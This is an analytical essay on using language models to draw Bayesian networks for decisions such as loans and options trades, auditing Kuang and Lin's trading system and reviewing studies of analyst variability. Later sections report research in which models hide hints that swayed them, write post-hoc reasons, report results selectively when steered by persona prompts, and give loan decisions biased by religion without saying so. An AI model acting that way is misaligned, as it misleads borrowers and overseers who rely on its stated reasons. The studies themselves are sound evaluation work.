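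Training a model only on earlier text avoids the problem, but such models are small. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes some of the largest, with 4 billion parameters, and reports that their language skills approach those of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, ordinary models from 2025 and 2023. A lender that uses a far stronger model to write its networks would learn little about that model by testing one of these. Old text can also contain newer material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces "Digitized by Google".

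The cleanest test uses only cases decided after the language model's training ended. But repayment takes months to observe, and the lender has to wait again whenever it switches to a newer model.

### Probabilities from the language model itself

When there are no records, a language model can supply a number for every line of a table. *BIRD* converts verbal ratings into percentages, and *ANCHOR* prompts the model directly for the probability of an outcome given each factor.

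Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of probabilities supplied by language models for these tables, in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They removed the tables from 80 published networks in fields such as medicine, engineering and business, and kept the graphs. Language models then filled in the tables from descriptions of the variables. In the more successful version, the model estimated the probability of each state separately, and a program scaled the estimates to add up to one.

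Nafar and colleagues measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical:

D = Σ p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the published probability of a state and q is the model's estimate. If the records show 0.69 for repayment and the model estimates 0.80, the divergence is about 0.05 bits. An estimate of 0.50 would give about 0.11 bits. For a whole network, the divergence of each table line is weighted by how often its combination of parents' states occurs.

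Ordinary language models did better than a table that gives every state the same probability. That is a weak baseline, but random numbers did worse than it, and so did the probabilities that the models internally assign to the next word. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without extended reasoning. GPT-4o was best overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to be overconfident. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

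The benchmark has two weaknesses. As with published graphs, the models may have seen the tables in training, which Nafar and colleagues acknowledge. The collection they drew on also includes networks whose tables came from experts or were made up for testing software, so matching those tables doesn't show that a model's probabilities are accurate.

### Mixing estimates with a few records

The estimates were more useful in combination with data. Nafar and colleagues treat them as imaginary records, a form of smoothing in which the language model decides how to divide these records among the states. The formula has the same form as the one that combines replies in *BayesAgent*:

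p = (αq + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the model's estimate for a state, c is the number of real records with that state, n is the number of real records on the line, and α is the number of imaginary records. Suppose the model estimates that 80% of borrowers will repay and α is 10. If four of six borrowers repaid, the entry is (8 + 4)/16, or 75%, and the model's estimate gets more than half of the weight. If 55 of 80 repaid, the entry is (8 + 55)/90, or 70%, and the model's estimate gets 11% of the weight.

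The method helped most with 3 to 30 records for a whole network. With 10,000, the data alone did best. In a further test, networks had to classify cases in nine real data sets. The table shows average F1 scores with GPT-4o's estimates and graphs that a program had learned from data:

| Records used for the tables | Records alone | Records and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
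| All training data | 0.71 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's estimates alone scored 0.57. The gain from adding them to records was statistically significant only when there were few records, and some data sets showed no gain. On a data set about puffins, adding the estimates to 10 records lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.91.

These conditions were more favorable than the lender's would be. The program had learned the graphs from the full training data even when the tables used only 10 records, and nobody had picked the records for their similarity to a case. If a language model both estimates the probabilities and selects the records, its estimates and its selection can be wrong in the same direction.

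A checker can't tell how much of a finished entry of 75% came from borrowers' records unless the lender stores the estimate, the counts and α.

### Surveys of simulated people

Rahul and Chowdhury collect many answers for each line instead of one. In their example about alternative medicine, a single request to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 100 fictional Indian patients with different ages, jobs and incomes. The language model then answered as each patient for every line of every table. A program dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and averaged the rest. The survey took 8,601 requests and two hours, and cost about six dollars.

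Averaging the answers can't remove an error that most of them share, however many fictional patients there are. The same is true of taking a vote over several readings of a letter.

Next, the program draws 100,000 simulated cases from the finished network and recalculates the tables from them. Rahul and Chowdhury describe this as a refinement that smooths out noise, but cases drawn from a table can only reproduce it with a little random error added. A checker who sees a table based on "100,000 observations" should check whether any of them came from real people.

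Rahul and Chowdhury also tested whether the network behaved as psychological theories predict, and they count seven of eleven expectations as confirmed. Their text and results table differ on which ones. For example, in the text they reject a joint effect of attitude and confidence that the table lists as validated. Even a consistent list would be weak evidence, because the graph came from the same theories and the language model was probably trained on text about them. They acknowledge that they have not compared the network with real customers and suggest running at least one survey with people.

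Their advice on documentation is more useful to an auditor. They recommend recording the model's provider and version, the fictional profiles and the prompts, and their software stores the answers. An auditor could then trace a table entry to the individual answers behind it. But nobody can say which training texts led the model to answer 0.8 instead of 0.6. Human experts can't fully account for their estimates either, but they can name cases they have worked on that an auditor can look up. If an auditor asks a language model for its reasons, it writes a new text, which may have nothing to do with how it produced the number.

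Testing the number on new borrowers can take a long time. If a line applies to one borrower in a hundred, the lender would need about 10,000 new borrowers to collect 100 relevant cases.

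## A published options-trading system, checked part by part

Kuang and Lin posted their options-trading system at the end of November 2025. In it, a language model writes a new Bayesian network for every trade, and they claim that each recommendation is auditable. They printed prompts, code and more than a dozen tables, so readers can check much of the system.

### How the wheel strategy works

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a certain date. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a trader sells a put with a strike of $95 for a premium of $150. If the share stays above $95, the put expires worthless and the trader keeps the $150. If the share falls to $80, the buyer will use the put, and the trader will have to pay $9,500 for shares worth $8,000, which traders call assignment. Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked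 Inputs* that the loss can be as large as the strike times 100, less the premium, which is $9,350 in this example.

After an assignment, the trader sells call options, which give other people the right to buy the shares at a fixed price. Once someone buys the shares, the trader goes back to selling puts. The strategy is called the wheel because it repeats this cycle.

A trader can avoid assignment by rolling the put, which means buying it back before it expires and selling one that expires later. The trader still takes the loss, because buying back the put costs at least $1,500 when the share is at $80.

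For each trade, Kuang and Lin's program sends GPT-4 the share's ticker symbol, price, volatility and trend, the general state of the market, and the VIX, an index of how much volatility traders expect. The prompt also includes numbers for the trader's stress, confidence and fear of missing out. GPT-4 returns a list of variables, a list of arrows and a short explanation. A program then fills the tables and calculates probabilities, such as the probability of assignment. The language model later analyzes the outcomes of the trades and adjusts later networks.

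### What the system earned

Kuang and Lin simulated trading from 2007 to September 2025. The Sharpe ratio in the next table is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much it fluctuates. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| Method | Return a year | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and Lin's system | 15.3% | 1.08 | 8.2% |
| Fixed network designed by an expert | 11.2% | 0.67 | 18.9% |
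| Simple trading rules | 9.8% | 0.52 | 22.1% |
| Best of 1,000 random graphs | 9.2% | 0.67 | 18.7% |
| Language model alone | 8.7% | 0.45 | 28.3% |
| QQQ, an index fund | 17.5% | 0.62 | 60.0% |

With a random graph, tables and exact calculation, the system earned half a percentage point more than the language model alone. Replacing the random graph with GPT-4's graphs added 6.1 points. If these figures hold, most of the gain comes from the choice of graph, the hardest part to check, and very little from the calculation, which anyone can repeat.

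The comparison may not isolate the graph's effect, however. The system made 8,919 trades, while the fixed network made 4,156 and the language model alone made 3,247. Kuang and Lin count rolls as trades, so the system may have rolled its puts more often, and some of the extra return could come from that.

Readers can recompute several figures from the table of yearly returns. The system's returns compound to 15.3% a year, as stated. The 17.5% given for QQQ is close to the simple average of its yearly returns, which compound to only 14.9% for 2007–2024. The system slightly beat the fund when both are compounded, so this mistake weakened Kuang and Lin's case. Their 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 16.8% is too narrow, an error that favors their case. The system's yearly returns range from 4.3% to 45.9%, and an ordinary calculation from the nineteen returns gives roughly 11% to 20%.

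### The test period and the drawdown

Kuang and Lin's abstract describes "nearly 19 years of out-of-sample testing", but they use 2007–2015 for training and 2016–2019 for validation. That leaves a test period of 5.75 years, from January 2020 to September 2025. This is still longer than the median test of 12 months that Zhang (2026) found across 91 papers on trading with language models in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*.

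The 15.3% covers all 18.75 years. According to the yearly table, the system earned 11.0% a year before the test period and 25.8% a year during it. Systems usually do worse on data that their designers did not use to build them, so this jump needs an explanation. Kuang and Lin report that PUTW, a fund that earns income by selling puts, returned 9.0% a year over the test period.

Kuang and Lin report a maximum drawdown of 8.2% in their results, but a "limited drawdown of only 18.3%" in a case study of March 2020. A maximum can't be smaller than one of the drawdowns it covers. The 8.2% could come from month-end values and the 18.3% from daily values, but then the daily maximum would be at least 18.3%. Using that maximum would lower the system's ratio of return to maximum drawdown from the reported 1.87 to at most 0.84.

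The case studies also describe positions of 20% in February 2020 and 25% in 2021. The sensitivity analysis lists a position limit of 10% and tests nothing above 20%.

### Assignment probabilities without assignments

Kuang and Lin give assignment probabilities of up to 0.25 and attribute them to historical data. Their results list no assignments in any of the 8,919 trades, so counting assignments in these records would not have produced a probability of 0.25.

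Smoothing could turn a zero into 0.25 only on a line with very few records. If the line has two records and smoothing adds one imaginary record for each of the two outcomes, the entry is (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.25. The case study's 15% for March 2020 would require about five records. In both cases, the whole probability of assignment would come from the imaginary records.

Perhaps "assignment" here means that a put would have been assigned if the system had not rolled it. This would be worth estimating from later share prices. But it isn't a count of what happened in the trades, and a checker would need to know how the program calculated it.

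The results list 1,563 puts sold, 5,803 rolls and 1,553 puts that expired worthless, which add up to exactly the total of 8,919 trades. So the total seems to count most puts twice, once at sale and again at expiry, and it includes no calls. This fits the absence of assignments, since the system never received any shares to sell calls on. The results therefore cover selling puts and rolling each one 3.7 times on average, not the full wheel.

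Each roll takes one purchase and one sale, so the returns depend heavily on trading costs. In *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight language models traded options that expire the same day, and three made a small average gain. All three gains disappeared when the researchers raised the trading cost from almost zero to the typical market level.

### Which records fill the tables

According to the abstract, the language model selects past trades from a dataset of 8,919, choosing those made in conditions similar to current ones. Elsewhere, Kuang and Lin describe a rolling window of 252 days, about one year of trading. A checker could reapply the window rule, but not the model's selection. The model might have selected only from trades within the window, but then in March 2020 it could not have used trades from the 2008 crash.

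The printed code has no step for selecting records. The language model is prompted for variables, arrows and an explanation, but not for past trades. The function that fills the tables receives only the finished graph, without the market conditions or a list of records from the language model, though it could apply a fixed window internally.

The dataset has 8,919 records, which is also the number of trades the system made in the simulation. If the system learned from its own trades, it had no records to use for its first trade in 2007, unless its early tables drew on later trades. The simulation would then have used knowledge of the future. The records are also fewer than they appear, because an average year has 476 trades by this count but only about 83 newly sold puts, which is too few for tables with several parents.

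### What the code checks

Kuang and Lin write that all graphs undergo "rigorous validation". The printed function makes four checks:

- the reply contains a list of variables and a list of arrows
- every arrow has two ends
- both ends are on the list of variables
- the arrows form no loop

These checks are useful, but they show only that the reply describes a possible graph. The function would accept a graph with no arrows, one with every arrow reversed, or one that lists volatility twice under different names. It also doesn't check whether the reply includes the explanation the prompt asks for.

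GPT-4's reply also contains no states or cut-points. Some other part of the program has to specify which data "trend" refers to and where high volatility begins. The psychological variables are even harder to match to data, because price records for 2007 contain nothing about a trader's stress.

If the reply isn't in the required format, another program searches it for phrases such as "X affects Y" and turns them into arrows, ignoring the rest of the sentence. For example, it would turn "It is doubtful that volatility affects assignment" into an arrow from volatility to assignment.

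After repeated failures, the system uses a template, and if that fails too, it uses a ready-made graph for the current state of the market. These fallbacks are sensible because they keep a faulty reply from stopping the system. But to find out why a graph contains a certain arrow, a checker first has to know whether GPT-4, the phrase search or a template put it there.

### How much the graphs vary

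Kuang and Lin write that their design "guarantees deterministic outputs", so that identical conditions always lead to the same decision. This is true of the calculation once the network exists, but their appendix shows that the language model did not always draw the same graph for the same scenario. They defined 25 market scenarios, had the model draw 20 graphs for each, and compared the graphs within each scenario. They measured the similarity of two graphs by dividing the number of arrows they share by the number of distinct arrows across both. The mean similarity was 0.78.

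If two graphs have 16 arrows each and share 14 of them, their similarity is 14/18, or 0.78, and each has two arrows that the other lacks. In the repayment example, reversing just one arrow changed the lender's choice of plan.

The 20 graphs came from prompts with different wording and randomness settings, so the variation under a single fixed prompt may be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that such agents don't reliably repeat their decisions when given identical inputs. Feedback from earlier trades can also change the network, so the same market conditions can lead to a different one a year later.

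The returns varied much less than the graphs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points a year. This is more reassuring for someone who owns the whole portfolio than for someone questioning one trade, because two graphs can lead to different trades and still produce similar returns over many years.

Another table in the appendix is inconsistent with the mean of 0.78. It lists 23% of the variations at a similarity of 0.9 to 1.0, 45% at 0.8 to 0.9, 28% at 0.7 to 0.8 and 4% at 0.6 to 0.7. The mean would be 0.84 if every value were in the middle of its range, and 0.787 even if every value were at the bottom. Either the two tables use different measures of similarity or one of them is wrong.

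### Does GPT-4 draw better graphs?

The main evidence for GPT-4's graphs is an ablation, an experiment that replaces one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Kuang and Lin generated 1,000 graphs with GPT-4 and 1,000 at random from the same variables, and reported the best from each set. They also describe a graph by an analyst with more than 15 years of experience in options trading, who saw neither GPT-4's graphs nor any results. A fixed template is the fourth kind of graph, but the table of results includes only three.

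| Graph | Return a year | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, best of 1,000 | 15.3% | 1.08 | 8.2% |
| Fixed template | 11.5% | 0.82 | 14.2% |
| Random, best of 1,000 | 9.2% | 0.67 | 18.7% |

The analyst's graph is missing, although it would have been the most informative comparison. The main results include a fixed network designed by an expert, with a return of 11.2%, but this may not be the analyst's graph.

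Reporting the best of 1,000 graphs treats the language model and the random graphs equally, but it favors both over the template, which had only one attempt. Someone who uses the system would get an ordinary graph. If returns vary between graphs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of 1,000 will typically be about 2.6 points above the average. An average graph from the language model would then have earned about 12.7%, and its lead over the template would shrink from 3.8 points to 1.2.

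But the main simulation, which did not involve picking the best of 1,000 graphs, also produced 15.3%. The Sharpe ratio and drawdown also match to the last digit, even though Kuang and Lin describe the ablation as separate runs. The table most likely repeats the main result.

The meaning of a single graph's return is also unclear, because the system is supposed to draw a new graph for every trade. If one graph used throughout earned 15.3%, drawing thousands of new ones did not improve the return.

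The random graphs were a weak baseline. Kuang and Lin drew them with equal probability from all possible graphs without loops, and such graphs link about half the pairs of variables. With 20 variables, that is about 100 arrows and five parents per variable. Many rows of the probability tables would then have few records or none. A fairer test would keep the arrows of GPT-4's graph and shuffle the variable names, as Eulig and colleagues do.

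Kuang and Lin disclosed how many graphs they tried, which is unusual. In Zhang's audit, only 17 of the 75 papers with a trading test either reported how many strategies or settings the researchers had searched or corrected their results for the search.

In the limitations section, Kuang and Lin write that the study "lacks ablation experiments" comparing the language model's networks with expert or random ones, and that it omits any analysis of consistency, but the appendix presents both. It presents them as a response to "concerns", so Kuang and Lin may have added the appendix later without updating the limitations section. To their credit, they state that they have no rigorous evidence that the graphs are causally accurate, suit the trades or are better than other graphs. This is still a fair description, given the problems with the ablation.

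### What GPT-4 knew about the tested years

Kuang and Lin used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, so that data could have covered almost 15 of the 18.75 years, including the first 21 months of the test period. They write that their test period "prevents data leakage". Splitting the trades by date keeps later trades out of the tables, but it can't prevent look-ahead leakage through the language model.

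The printed prompt contains no date, but it includes the ticker, the share price and the VIX. By the end of the simulation, the VIX had closed above 80 only in late 2008 and in March 2020. On such days, GPT-4 could easily have identified the crash from the prompt. So when it changed its networks in March 2020 to emphasise volatility, it may have been responding to the market data or using what it had learned about the crash in training.

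Zhang identified 51 papers whose tests might overlap with the language model's training data, and 50 of them did not control for the overlap.

*Profit Mirage* (2025), which Ren and colleagues summarise, found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51–62% after their training data ended. Kuang and Lin's returns show no such fall, averaging 14.0% a year for 2007–2021 and 20.7% from 2022 on. This is evidence that GPT-4's memory was not the main source of the returns. It doesn't rule out hindsight, because the people who wrote the prompts and chose the trading limits also knew how most of those years had turned out.

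### What no reader can settle

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to Kuang and Lin's work or tried to replicate it. Wang and Saxena include the system in a security comparison of 26 options-trading tools and class it as advisory because it can't place orders.

Newer language models have had little success with related strategies. Luo and colleagues had eight of them, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3-Flash, trade with market data from 2025. When the models sold calls on shares they held, which is the second half of the wheel, seven earned less than if they had just held the shares, and the eighth earned 0.34 percentage points more. When they bought protection against falling prices, all eight earned less, by 3 to 14 points, although seven reduced their largest losses. These models chose trades directly, without a Bayesian network, so the results don't refute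 Kuang and Lin's, but they suggest that using options to beat a simple strategy is difficult.

Kuang and Lin printed so many numbers and so much code that readers can find the contradictions in their paper. If a language model had only recommended selling a put, readers would have had no calculations to check. This supports the argument that inspectable models are easier to criticise. But most of the errors readers can catch this way are in the reported results and the program around the language model. To judge a particular trade, they would need material that a paper with thousands of trades can't print in full.

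| Open question | What a checker would need |
|---|---|
| Where did a 15% probability of assignment come from? | The counts on that line of the table and the amount the program added to them |
| Did the language model or a fixed window choose the records? | The list of trades behind each table |
| How many graphs came from a template? | A log of how the system produced each graph |
| Was the maximum drawdown 8.2% or at least 18.3%? | The daily value of the portfolio |
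| Did GPT-4 rely on memory in March 2020? | New trades, made after the model's training ended |
| Was the graph for a given trade right? | Evidence about causes from outside the trading records |

Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, so such gaps are normal. With better records, an auditor could answer the first four questions in the table, but not the last, even if Kuang and Lin had saved every prompt and reply. The graph for one day in March 2020 applied to market conditions with very few precedents, so there is little data to test whether the arrows it leaves out should be there. The same trades could also fit another graph with some of the arrows reversed.

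## How much the choice of model varies, and whether its origin matters

When Kuang and Lin had GPT-4 draw graphs for the same market scenario again, the new graphs usually shared most, but not all, of their arrows with the old ones. Data analysts also make different choices when they start from the same material. In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. An analyst decides what to measure, which cases to include and what to hold constant, and each decision leads to further ones. The published result comes from one series of choices, and readers can't see what results other choices would have produced.

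The lender's 700 records can lead to different conclusions, depending on the modelling choices. Plan X looks better if the arrears came before the plan, while Plan Y looks better if they came after it or if the network omits them. If a language model leaves out the arrow from plan to repayment, the plans look the same. Even five modelling decisions with two reasonable options each allow 32 analyses.

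Gelman and Loken mainly argued that this is a problem even for an honest analyst who runs a single analysis. If the records had looked slightly different, the same analyst might have made different choices, so the result depends on chance in a way that its p-value doesn't account for.

### How much people disagree

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) provides a broad baseline for how much human analysts' conclusions vary. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts retested the same claim on the original data. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. But all the analysts supported the original claim for only 34 of the 100 studies.

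The estimated effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts who rated their own statistical skills more highly were no closer to the published results. So analysts often disagree about whether an effect exists and how large it is, but they seldom reach opposite conclusions.

### How far a prompt can steer the result

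Language models can now run whole analyses as agents, writing, running and revising code without help. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyse public appointments in a Canadian province, in 480 attempts. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign, and even attempts with identical settings could give different results. Much of the variation came from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records or handled missing values. But most of the slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the overall conclusion usually stayed the same.

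In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested whether a prompt can push such variation in a chosen direction. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets: red cards in football, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and surveys of American voters. Each agent received a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and made the other decisions itself.

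The prompts described five personas. One suspected that the hypothesis was false, one was neutral and one expected it to be true. The prompts told the other two to search for supporting results, and the more extreme version made maximising the supporting evidence the main goal. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most extreme persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Expectations alone made only a modest difference.

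A language model that audited the full transcripts passed 67% of the runs. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme persona and 23% of those with the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between personas but didn't close it. In a few runs, the agent misread the direction of its own result. The auditor didn't always catch this error, and the researchers had to correct these cases with a simple rule.

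Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found larger effects from only stating a belief in a short paragraph of the prompt. They used four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Every prompt also asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent ran 100 analyses in ten rounds, saw the results after each round, and then chose one analysis to report.

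On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs reported effects on welfare support that differed by 2.0 percentage points for each one-point increase in the immigrant share. Among 42 human teams with known views, the gap was 2.8 points. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real effect, the agents' gap shrank to 0.8 points.

The logs show that the two groups' results were almost identical in the first round. The gap arose later, when pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration by new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and anti-immigration agents more often used the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. At the end, the agents also tended to report an analysis that fitted their belief better than the average of their recent ones. Belief may have mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues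 because the agents had to run 100 analyses and pick one.

Another language model reviewed a summary of each reported analysis and found no major error in 137 of 160 (86%). Three experts with doctoral-level statistical training each reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The experts often disagreed, so a pass is only moderate evidence that an analysis was sound. Even perfect reviewers would have missed the selection, because the summaries described only the analysis the agent chose to report.

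### The m-value

A p-value allows for chance in the data but ignores the choice of analysis. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors. A low m-value means that few such analyses give a result as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

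1. A language model writes personas for, against and neutral towards the claim.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data, and a program logs every analysis they try.
3. A reviewing model removes the analyses with major errors.
4. A program counts the shares of the remaining results at or below t and at or above t, and doubles the smaller share.

For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses remained, and the whole exercise cost about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

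Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people drew their analyses from the same pool as the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods the agents rarely try, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent used. When the researchers rebuilt the pool with another company's agent, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

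The lender could calculate an m-value for a network. Suppose its system recommends plan Y, with a calculated advantage of 4.6 percentage points. The lender has language models write 200 more networks from the same records, and 6 of them (3%) give plan Y an advantage at least that large. The m-value is twice that share, or 0.06. A low m-value means that a result is unusual, but the result can still be correct. For example, if the arrears figures date from after the start of the plan, those six may be the only networks with the right graph.

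### What carries over to networks

The agents in these experiments ran statistical analyses of whole datasets. None wrote a Bayesian network for a single decision, so the percentages can't be applied to per-case networks. But the two tasks involve similar choices. Choosing a measure of immigration is like defining arrears, choosing a sample is like selecting records, and deciding what to hold constant is like deciding whether arrears belong in the network and which way their arrows point.

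Per-case networks may be easier to steer in some respects. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, whereas whoever builds a per-case network also chooses the variables. The immigration data covered about 152,000 respondents, while a row in a probability table may be based on six records, so adding or dropping one changes the entry noticeably.

However, the agents' beliefs made almost no difference in the first round, before they had seen any results. A language model that writes one graph and never sees the posterior has less opportunity to search for a preferred answer. This protection is weaker if a system lets the model revise the graph after the calculation, or feeds back the outcomes of earlier decisions, as Kuang and Lin's does. With only three variables, a capable model could probably also work out in advance which plan would come out best under each graph.

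### Perfect repetition and wrong answers

Consistency is weak evidence of correctness, though a system that draws the same graph every time would remove one source of variation. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three language models a table of gene statistics and asked for the 20 top-ranked genes from a group of borderline cases. A standard statistical program produced the reference list. The next table shows how similar the lists were, from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (identical).

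| Model | Between ten repeats | With the reference list | Between two wordings of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the three models gave identical answers across runs, but only Gemini's matched the reference. Gemini's list changed almost completely when a reworded prompt shifted the emphasis between statistical significance and effect size, though this was partly a reasonable response to a different request. Claude also failed the simpler task of picking out the rows below a threshold, and in another task it returned 20 names per run that were not in the table, so it may not have read the table properly. The study used only one dataset, but it shows why an auditor who gets the same graph ten times still has to compare it with something outside the model.

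### What a stated reason reveals

Kuang and Lin ask the language model for a short explanation of each graph, which a checker would naturally read first. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible explanation shows only that a language model can write one, not what led to the decision. Researchers test whether a model's explanations reveal what influenced it by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

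Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who had added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young used 498 questions, hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a newer model from the same family. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The share of these cases in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. It also depended on the hint:

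| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert supposedly believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hints that models least often acknowledged resemble notes in an ordinary loan file, such as a manager's preference for plan X or the system's own earlier recommendation.

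The exact rates are uncertain. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the earlier experiment, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them. Classifying the same cases by a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. But the reasoning mentioned the hint far more often than the final answer did, in about 87.5% of cases compared with about 28.6%, by a rough keyword count. An explanation printed next to a graph is part of the final answer, so it can omit an influence that the reasoning mentions.

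Asking a model afterwards why it made a choice may not reveal the reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of three models to include a reason for leaving out an obvious item, such as Einstein in a list of great scientists. The models usually left the item out. When the researchers asked why, between 1% and 71% of replies disclosed the inserted reason, depending on the model and the kind of reason. Many of the other replies gave a sensible but unrelated explanation.

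In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on a task close to the lender's, using pairs of loan applications meant to differ in only one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often, and usually didn't cite their tone.

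These shifts are small, and most decisions did not change. Using a language model to edit the applications may have introduced other differences, although the researchers filtered out many poor edits. But if a lender had 50,000 applicants in each of two otherwise identical groups, a gap of 3.7 percentage points would mean 1,850 more approvals in one group, and the explanations would seldom reveal why.

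*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on affordable housing, asking for a reason before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the main choices. A model may therefore draw a different graph if it is asked to explain itself first.

There is also evidence that explanations are useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its decision in a similar case, for example about a patient of a different age. Five other language models made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

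(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 points it could have gained, so the score is 30%. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same decision, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

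But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve. Explanations can therefore help someone who studies a system over many cases, but a borrower can't tell whether their own explanation is misleading.

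### A graph fitted to a preferred answer

Suppose a language model reads a borrower's letter and favours plan X, perhaps because of the letter's tone. It can draw the arrears-first graph and explain that staff look at the debt before they assign a plan. If it favours plan Y, it can draw the plan-first graph and explain that high first instalments leave some borrowers further behind. Both explanations are reasonable. Either way, the software will correctly calculate that the favoured plan is better, and the result will look as if it came from the graph.

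Language models can work backwards in this way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that researchers can often read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it has written any reasoning. When they altered this activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the reasoning sometimes contained invented facts that supported that answer, or a conclusion that did not follow from the facts.

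None of these experiments involved graphs, so nobody knows how often a language model fits a graph to an answer. Having the model name the factors before it sees the case, as BIRD does, can limit this risk, because the tone of a letter can then affect only how the model reads the case.

### Does it matter where a graph came from?

A defender of these systems can accept all this evidence and still argue that a graph's origin is irrelevant. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, the grounds for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves.

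This argument suits graphs well because anyone with suitable data can test a graph's claims without knowing who made them. Each missing arrow implies an independence, and each table entry predicts how often something will happen. A graph drawn by a language model can be correct even if the model's reasoning was bad.

The argument works when the graph is fixed before it is tested on new cases. Suppose the lender approves one network, then compares its predictions with how the next 1,000 borrowers repay. The language model may have tried hundreds of graphs on the old records and written a misleading explanation for the one it chose, but it could not have fitted that graph to repayments that had not happened yet.

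A test on the old records gives no such protection. If a model tests 20 arrows that have no real effect, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A checker who sees only the arrow that passed would mistake it for a real finding.

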